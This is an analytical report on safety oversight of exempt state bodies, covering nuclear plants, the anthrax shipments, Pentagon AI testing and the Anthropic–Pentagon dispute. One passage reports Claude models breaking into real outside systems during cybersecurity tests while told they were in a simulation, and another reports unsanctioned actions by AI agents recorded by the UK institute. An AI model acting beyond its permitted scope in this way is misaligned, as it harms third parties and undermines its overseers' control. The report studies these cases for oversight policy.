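An American company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. But the Energy Department can itself authorise reactors for government purposes, as can the Defense Department when the president directs it to (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The Energy Department and its predecessors wrote and enforced the safety rules for the plants that made nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s the department claimed these plants were also exempt from the main hazardous waste law, which Congress had passed in 1976.

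The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon components. In 1983 the Department of Energy disclosed that Y-12 had released, or could not account for, about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Chromium, cadmium and other pollutants had also leaked into groundwater and nearby streams. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) calls Hanford, a site in Washington state that made plutonium, the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere.

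The association, which campaigns for arms control, blames secrecy. It argues that the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to get as many weapons as possible, and that this seriously harmed workers and neighbours. But most of Y-12's mercury had escaped before the hazardous-waste law existed, at a time when private chemical firms also dumped toxic waste. Putting the plant under civilian rules in the 1950s would have changed little, because there were few such rules. The exemption better explains why bad practices continued into the 1980s, when private factories already needed permits.

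### Two lawsuits and an act of Congress

Two environmental groups sued the department over Y-12, and the state of Tennessee joined them. The hazardous-waste law covered federal sites except where it was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, the law under which the department ran the plant. The department argued that the two laws conflicted in three ways. The judge, Taylor (1984), in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, rejected all three arguments:

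| The department's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The Atomic Energy Act bars states from regulating the department's activities | Y-12 already came under state and local rules through other environmental laws |
| The Act lets the department set its own health and safety standards | It does not give the department the sole right to set them |
| The waste law would force the department to disclose weapons secrets | The department had offered no evidence of this, and could ask the president for an exemption if it was true |

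The department had apparently never asked for that exemption, which would have required the president to take responsibility for one particular site. The blanket exemption it claimed rested only on its own reading of the law. The Department of Justice had taken a more moderate view while the lawsuit was pending. Its lawyers thought the department could escape particular waste rules, for example if following them would reveal restricted data or prevent it from doing work that Congress had authorised.

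Taylor also found that the department had violated the Clean Water Act, which the department accepted applied to Y-12. Its permit covered four discharge points, but more than 200 other pipes emptied into a single creek. Some of the pollution at Y-12 therefore resulted from a failure to enforce a law that covered the plant, rather than from the exemption.

Taylor ordered the department to apply for the missing permits but did not fine it or issue an injunction. His reasons were that the plant was a "unique and essential element" of the country's nuclear defence and that the department had already begun to reduce the harm. A private chemical works could also argue that it had begun to reduce the harm, but it could rarely claim to be essential to national defence.

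A second lawsuit tested whether a state could fine the department. Ohio sued it in 1986 over a uranium-processing plant at Fernald, which had no hazardous-waste permit. The two sides settled nearly all of the case, but not the penalties for past violations, which Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) puts at $250,000. An appeals court sided mostly with Ohio in 1990.

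The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 1992. It distinguished coercive fines, which make an offender obey a court order, from punitive fines, which punish past violations. The department admitted that it could face coercive fines, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly waived the government's sovereign immunity from punitive fines.

Ohio had argued that federal sites would not comply without the threat of punitive fines. The justices found this too pessimistic, because an agency that defied a court order could face fines just as large, and its officials could go to jail. But they accepted that an agency might break a law it would have obeyed under the threat of punitive fines. This is a serious weakness, because an agency that faces only coercive fines pays nothing for violations before the court order and can save money by waiting until somebody sues.

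Congress responded within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act in October 1992, which made federal sites liable for both kinds of fine under the hazardous-waste law. It also let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies under that law, as it does to companies. But Congress did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act, so a state can fine a federal plant for leaking waste drums but not for past pollution of a river. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether the Clean Air Act allows punitive fines against federal sites.

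The sums in dispute were tiny compared with the cost of cleaning up the damage. The department finished the clean-up at Fernald in 2006 at a cost of about $4.4 billion, more than 17,000 times the penalty Ohio had sought. In 2019 it estimated that the remaining work at Hanford would cost between $323 billion and $677 billion. In 1995, GAO counted 19 of the department's facilities on the EPA's list of priority sites for clean-up.

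Taxpayers are paying these bills decades after the managers who saved money by dumping waste retired. A $250,000 fine would have had little effect on those managers' decisions, even if it had come out of their own budgets. Permits and court orders may have done more, because they require a plant to change how it operates.

### A safety board that can advise but not order

In 1988 Congress created the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the nuclear weapons plants. The board reviews the Department of Energy's safety standards, investigates problems and sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but can refuse. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of facilities at Savannah River, South Carolina, that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. The board could then only require yearly reports on the department's own improvements,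 and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

The board cannot order anything, so its influence depends on what it can see and whom it can tell. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the information it considers necessary. In 2018 the department tried to decide what the board could see, and Congress amended the law to stop the department from doing so.

The dispute resumed in March 2026, when two senior officials told the department's field offices to withhold draft safety standards from the board and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. They argued that the board's staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allows. They also wanted to protect confidential advice to the president and the secretary, and pointed out that the department is responsible for the safety of many facilities that the board does not oversee.

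The next month, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in a letter to the secretary that he may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board has an interest in defending its own powers, but the wording of the law supports it on the main point, because it lets the board, not the secretary, judge what information is necessary.

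In its July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described its access problems as "the most significant in its history". The Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight of its requests in six months. Several concerned Nevada, where the department conducts nuclear experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Another was for technical reviews from Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Officials had relied on those reviews to permanently exempt two projects there from basic nuclear safety requirements. They replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

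The board also had to abandon a review of Pantex's electrical testers, which help protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity. Earlier, after workers at the plant complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe, the board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for responding to them.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reported that only two of the board's five seats were filled in August 2025, and that one of those members' terms ended that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government appointed more members. It could then offer only informal advice, which the energy secretary has no duty to answer. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House has not nominated enough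 people to fill the seats.

The public has also lost information. The board suspended many of its routine reports on individual sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November. The department is reviewing about 80 of its internal orders to speed up weapons work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). If safety at the plants gets worse, outsiders may take longer to notice than they would have a few years ago.

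### The helicopter that did not broadcast its position

Aircraft in busy American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, a system that continually broadcasts their position. Federal rules let the armed forces and other government agencies switch it off for a "sensitive government mission". The exemption depends on a flight's purpose, but agencies interpreted the permitted purpose broadly enough to cover routine flights.

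On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a training flight, but its crew was not using ADS-B Out (which broadcasts an aircraft's location) because of security concerns, according to Funk (2026), *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

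A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, issued a statement of probable cause that began with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, as quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blamed the FAA and the Army for failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The final report made 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*.

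The Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, but this was not the main cause of the collision. Other pilots need ADS-B In equipment to receive that broadcast, and the jet did not have this equipment, which no rule required. Controllers could already see the helicopter on radar. The collision might still have happened even if the Army crew had switched on ADS-B Out.

Investigators put more emphasis on warning the pilots. The NTSB has said that wider use of ADS-B equipment could have prevented the accident (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). It recommended requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out. Its staff also simulated a helicopter fitted with a collision-avoidance system still under development, and reported that the system cut the risk of a near collision by more than half (NTSB, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving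 US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

The larger failure was at the FAA, which regulates aviation but also runs the control towers and approves the helicopter routes, so it supervised itself in that work. The FAA had plenty of warning. Early in its investigation, the NTSB found that helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Reports of near misses did not prevent the accident because nobody with the power to move the helicopter route acted on them.

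The House and Senate passed competing bills in response and disagreed for months about how to treat the armed forces. Their negotiators reached a final deal on 7 December 2026, though Congress had yet to pass it. By the end of 2031, every aircraft that must broadcast its position would also need to carry ADS-B In, military aircraft included. Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a statement from the committee's Democrats, lists the changes to the exemption:

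- Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions.
- The FAA would have a year to change its regulations and agreements to match, and would have to review the exceptions every year.
- GAO would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit how well the FAA oversees the exemption, and agencies that use it would face annual compliance reviews.

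The details show that the bill would only narrow the exemption, although the statement says at one point that the bill "eliminates" it. Aircraft on secret operations could still fly without broadcasting their position. The main gain is that officials outside the armed forces would check whether flights described as sensitive really were.

The NTSB, like the nuclear safety board, can only recommend changes. According to Daleo, 47 of its 50 recommendations were still open when the negotiators reached their deal. Unlike the nuclear board, though, the NTSB was reporting on a crash that had killed 67 people, which made its findings hard for Congress to ignore.

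### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was not exempt from safety rules. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by two civilian departments, covers laboratories that hold dangerous germs, including military ones. Its rules applied to live anthrax but not to dead spores, which other laboratories use to test detection equipment. Once Dugway's own staff concluded that they had killed a batch, the rules no longer applied and the laboratory could post it like an ordinary chemical.

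Staff at Dugway exposed the spores to gamma radiation and then tried to grow bacteria from a small sample. If nothing grew, they treated the whole batch as dead. This kind of test can easily miss a few survivors. If ten spores survive and the tester samples a twentieth of the batch, the chance of missing all of them is about 60 per cent.

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a sample from Dugway. GAO later reported that Dugway had sent 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The U.S. Army said the recipients were in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Pentagon's first review, in July 2015, had listed only 86 locations. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

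That review found that four military laboratories had produced 149 batches of supposedly dead anthrax since 2003. Investigators tested 33 of the batches still held at Dugway and found live anthrax in 17, according to U.S. Forces Korea. Dugway's own tests had missed the problem for more than a decade.

The reviewers could not identify a single root cause. In passages quoted by Inside Defense, they concluded that staff seemed to have followed their written procedures and that the procedures were at fault. The procedures had weaknesses in the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the episode "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

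The Army's investigation, finished that December, also found too little evidence to name a single point of failure, but its investigators criticized individuals more harshly. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* reports that they faulted William King, who commanded the laboratory from 2009 to 2011, for actions that "perpetuated a complacent atmosphere". They also wrote that he had played down earlier incidents.

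The two inquiries suggest different remedies. If a complacent commander was the problem, personal penalties like those China introduced for managers of state firms might have helped. If the procedures were faulty, an inspector who only checked that staff followed them would have approved the laboratory. Someone needed to test whether the procedures worked, as the Maryland laboratory did by accident.

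Military laboratories that handled such germs had also not been inspected regularly, and some had never been inspected. The Pentagon did not make sure that laboratories fixed the faults inspectors found, or that the fixes lasted. Although the law formally covered Dugway, it had therefore given the public little protection.

Military ownership is less clearly to blame. In 2014 one of the regulator's civilian laboratories, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, sent live anthrax to colleagues who thought it was dead. Like the army laboratory, it had trusted an unreliable method. A fair comparison would need failure rates for military, civilian and private laboratories that used similar methods, and neither inquiry provided them.

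After the discovery, the Pentagon reviewed its procedures, and Congress asked GAO to check whether the Pentagon had carried out the Army's recommendations. In 2017 regulators tightened the civilian rules, which now require laboratories to show that their methods for killing dangerous germs work. This closed a gap that had affected every laboratory, military or not. AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities, because a negative result may mean only that the test was too weak to detect them.

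### Exempt programmes that did not fail

Disasters produce inquiries, court records and news stories, but an exempt programme that runs safely for fifty years produces few of these. Anyone who judges exemptions by their best-known failures will therefore tend to overestimate the danger. Secrecy can cause the opposite error, which need not cancel out the first. For decades, for example, the public did not know how much mercury had escaped from Y-12.

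Supervised bodies also have disasters, such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the reactor belonged to private companies and had a civilian licence. Individual cases can show how an exemption let a problem persist, but not whether exempt bodies fail more often than supervised ones.

The US Navy's reactor programme is the strongest evidence that an exempt body can be safe. It needs no civilian licence for the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers, and it sets and enforces its own safety standards. When Congress created the nuclear safety board in 1988, it excluded naval reactors from the board's remit. The Department of Energy (2025) reported that the programme was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 years of operation across all its reactors. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2017) wrote that it had never had a nuclear accident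 or a release of radioactivity that affected human health.

These are the programme's claims about itself, and outsiders cannot inspect all the evidence for them. But a serious accident would be hard to hide for long, since thousands of sailors live beside the reactors and the ships visit foreign ports. Two American nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, and the programme does not count either loss as a nuclear accident.

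Even a perfect record leaves some room for luck. American commercial reactors that are cooled by water, as the Navy's are, have had one partial meltdown in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors had the same underlying risk, the chance of no such accident in 7,600 reactor-years would be

e^(−7,600/5,000) ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that naval reactors are not much more dangerous than licensed ones, but weaker evidence that they are safer. The comparison is also rough, because naval reactors are much smaller than commercial ones.

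Several features of the programme probably helped. One director is responsible for its reactors from design to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run them. He reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department. He serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a post, so a director who approves a poor design is likely to still be in charge when it causes trouble. The Pentagon's AI strategy spreads responsibility far more widely, and its officials may have moved on before a fault appears.

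The programme's independence also has a legal basis that its superiors cannot easily remove. President Reagan set out the director's powers in a 1982 executive order, and according to the U.S. Code, Congress has required the order to stay in force until a later law changes it. A defence secretary cannot waive those powers the way the Barrier Removal Board can waive most of the Pentagon's internal rules on AI.

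The programme accepts some outside scrutiny as well. It sends new reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for review, although it does not need the commission's approval, and publishes yearly reports on radiation and waste. It also has its own reasons to be cautious, because a reactor accident could kill the crew, disable an expensive ship and lead allies to close their ports to the rest of the fleet.

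The weapons plants had few of these advantages. They belonged to the same department and worked with similar materials, but contractors ran most of them under pressure to produce. Dumping waste mainly harmed workers, neighbours and later taxpayers. Two exempt programmes within one government could therefore have very different records. The Soviet navy's reactors had no outside regulator either, and accidents on its submarines killed naval personnel in 1961 and 1985.

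No study has separated the effects of the programme's structure, its legal protection and its self-interest, so it is unclear which of them another agency would need to copy. Self-interest may be the hardest to reproduce, because a submarine crew shares the danger from its reactor, while the people who build a surveillance or targeting model may be far from those it harms.

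## What can be observed of safety practice at state-linked AI developers

Nobody outside government knows how many military or intelligence AI systems are in use, how often they fail or how officials respond when they do, whereas outsiders can count the Navy's reactors and the years they have run. The public evidence on these AI systems is indirect and comes mostly from auditors, testimony to Congress and a legal dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers. Most of it is American, probably because few other governments publish even this much.

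### Fewer people to check new weapons

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen weapons testing for more than forty years. The armed services conduct the tests and the office checks their work. The office is part of the Pentagon rather than an outside regulator, but its staff do not work for the services that want the weapons.

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 members of the armed forces, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing delivery of the best systems to soldiers. Bloomberg Government's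 *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its 2025 list. The staffing level Hegseth ordered would leave nearly four programmes for each person in the office, up from fewer than two. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They thought weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach soldiers, and they worried that the services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier, a faster route for buying weapons.

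A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms where staff handle classified material. It also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Their replacements may find it harder to stand up to the officers who run weapons programmes. The office missed Congress's 60-day deadline for reporting on how the reorganisation affected its testing work.

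These findings concern capacity, not the number of faulty weapons, and rest largely on what staff told the auditors. They apply mainly to AI inside weapons, since an office chatbot would not normally be on the list. But the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would give this same office the job of checking autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, and the office may not have enough people to do it.

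### What auditors found in testing policy and purchasing

The Pentagon's written policies on testing had weaknesses too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that GAO found them "not fully consistent" with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Early and repeated testing matters more for AI than for a gun or a radio, because each retraining can change how a model behaves.

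According to a separate audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023. The auditors reviewed 13 AI purchases at several departments, including Defense. Agencies were not systematically recording what they learned, which made it harder to reuse good contract terms or improve testing, as Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains. A team that finds a flaw in a supplier's model may therefore never warn the next team to buy it. Civilian departments had the same problem, so military secrecy cannot be the only cause.

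Auditors also need a list of systems to audit. In 2022 GAO noted that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects left out classified ones. The public and most researchers were least able to examine those projects in any other way.

### Rapid growth and some strict rules

The Pentagon is expanding its use of AI much faster than auditors can follow. Cameron Stanley, then its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that the chatbot platform GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He put the number of people trained at more than 30,000, or about one user in forty (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

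Stanley also described the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. It had over 50,000 users. Together with a related data platform, it had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Stanley said the two systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, he said coordinating targets now took hours instead of weeks. The two figures may refer to different steps.

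Stanley wrote that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to extend it to three million users. He gave no error rate, test result or count of incidents for any of these systems, though the Pentagon may have measurements that justify his confidence. If only 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, there would have been 130 mistaken strikes. The real rate could be lower or higher than human analysts would have achieved without the software.

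The department has also written some careful rules. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers software that military staff and contractors write with the help of AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes its main requirements:

- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security.
- Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same security tests as code written by hand.
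- Each project must record which models, versions and important datasets it used.
- Before using an AI tool in operations, a unit must check that it performs well enough and that its risks are under control, and must then keep monitoring it.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets comparable rules for ordinary programming at private firms, so on this point the Pentagon, though exempt, has set itself stricter rules than lawmakers set for companies. However, the instruction is an internal rule that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive. The department has published the instruction but not how well its units comply with it.

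### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the relationship in unusual detail. The company's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

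In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers wrote existing surveillance law without AI in mind. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

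Hegseth had met him two days earlier. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

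Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. He also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

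Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also said that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

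Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
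| Main reason | The government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other "black box" models, and that officials had made procedural errors in the designation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

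Her ruling did not clear the company under the second law. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The appeals court then upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's systems, according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

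### Why a supplier's terms are a weak substitute for law

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin's order describes the limits as purely contractual. The company cannot see the department's prompts or how it uses the model. The military version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. A civilian regulator can usually demand records or send an inspector, but Anthropic would have learned of a violation only from the Pentagon or a leak.

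The same facts weaken Michael's warning about sabotage, but Thayer's argument about who should decide is stronger. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a future supplier might set limits for worse reasons than his. However, under "all lawful uses," the law sets the limits, and Congress has written few laws about military AI. Trump withdrew the 2024 framework's specific bans in June 2026.

The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic, and had largely done so by early September. The ban on dealings with other contractors threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the loss of the military contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Lin found the ban unlawful, but only after six months of litigation, and other suppliers may have concluded that it is safer not to ask for limits.

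A contract would have replaced little of what civilian safety rules require, even if the customer had obeyed it. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the Pentagon could use its AI for, but did not require the Pentagon to report incidents or publish test results.

The case did reveal some good practice. Before the Pentagon adopts each new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Although the department is exempt and no civilian safety law requires the tests, it still does them. The difficulty of the tests and the number of models that fail them are not public.

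The judges who doubted Anthropic's case were worried about both the company and its technology. At the May hearing, one called the model "unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government accepts that Claude's replacements are black boxes too, so if these concerns are a good reason to exclude Claude, they are also a reason to test the replacements thoroughly.

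### Who would hear about an accident

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had behaved recklessly.

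Suppose a US military or intelligence agency had made the same mistake with a model of its own. The rules covered so far would have worked as follows:

| Who might hear | Private developer | US military or intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Must be told of certain incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills | No duty |
| The EU's AI Office | Must be told if the incident is serious and the model falls under the strictest EU rules | No duty if the system is exclusively military |
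| Congress | No general duty | Intelligence agencies must tell the intelligence committees of significant failures, usually in secret |
| The company whose system the model entered | No duty in these AI laws | No duty in these AI laws |

No published AI rule would have required the agency to tell anyone outside government. Congress might have heard, but only if the agency had decided that a testing accident was significant. The victim might have noticed the intrusion without learning who was behind it. China's armed forces would also have had no published duty to tell a civilian body, because Chinese law leaves military network security to the Central Military Commission.

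Private and state-linked developers differ less in their legal duties than in what the public has learned about them. California's law probably did not require Anthropic to report its four incidents, because nobody appears to have been hurt. The company had other reasons to disclose them. The victims could have gone public first, and customers and investors might have punished a cover-up. An intelligence agency faces fewer such pressures and can classify the whole episode.

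A contractor would not reliably supply the missing information, since it may be unable to see what its model does on a military system. Even routine facts about these relationships can require a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

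State bodies can disclose unsanctioned actions by AI agents when disclosure is part of their job. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such cases and disclosed them. The institute tests models and gains credibility by reporting what it finds, whereas an agency that uses a model in secret operations gains nothing from reporting.

### State-backed civilian laboratories

Safety practice is easier to observe at laboratories that publish research. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sets two thresholds for each type of danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend its development or release.

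In a companion report, the laboratory applied these thresholds to recent models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

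Here a state-backed laboratory did better than some private rivals. DeepSeek, whose models are far more widely used, had published no comparable framework by the end of 2025. The laboratory has less to lose because it earns its reputation from research. It can publish a finding that models are dangerous as a research result, while the same finding could delay a company's product. China's legal duties do not explain the difference, since the registration rules focus on content and apply to both. Publishing a framework does not show that the laboratory would obey it if one of its own models crossed a red line.

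Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that makes the Falcon models, has a weaker public record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined private developers in promising to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR listed twelve developers with such policies, including G42, an Abu Dhabi company with state investors, but not the institute. Both developers have ties to the same government, so those ties alone cannot explain the difference. The institute's missing framework is less serious because Falcon models have been less capable than the leading private ones.

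Independent scorecards do not show how state and private developers compare. The best known, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, gave no company more than a C+ in 2025 and did not grade any state laboratory or military developer. The index also relies heavily on published documents, so an intelligence agency would score badly however carefully it tested its models.

### How to read silence

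A company's clean public record is some evidence that it is safe, because a company with many accidents would probably have been caught. A secret agency's clean record is much weaker evidence. To use invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of safe companies and 40 per cent of unsafe ones get through a year without a public incident. A quiet year then cuts the odds that a company is unsafe by more than half, since 40 ÷ 90 is about 0.44. If the figures for secret agencies are 99 and 97 per cent, a quiet year cuts the odds by only about 2 per cent. The same problem arises whenever secrecy makes careless agencies almost as likely as careful ones to avoid a public incident.

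Public information about safety practice at state-linked AI developers is not a representative sample. Officials describe successes to Congress because they want funding, and lawsuits reveal disputes. Staff cuts at a test office are easy to see because its size is public, but a large, skilled team testing classified models at the National Security Agency could leave no public trace.

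## Reasons for exempting the state and rules designed to answer them

Defenders of exemptions argue that civilian safety rules would expose secrets, delay urgent work, take decisions away from elected governments or duplicate military law. They rarely argue that state bodies should be free to run unsafe AI. These concerns are each partly right, but lawmakers can often meet them by changing how a duty works instead of removing the duty. Several bills in the US Congress attempt this for military AI, and older laws show how similar arrangements have worked in other fields.

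### Secrecy

A published safety report can reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. If a navy disclosed that its AI model often misses submarines in shallow water, enemy crews would know where to hide. American hazardous-waste law addresses this kind of problem by letting the president exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if doing so is in "the paramount interest of the United States".

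Secrecy is a reason to limit who sees a test's results, but not to skip the test. Publication is the only main duty in civilian AI laws that needs a public audience. An agency could carry out the others and report to outside inspectors with security clearance.

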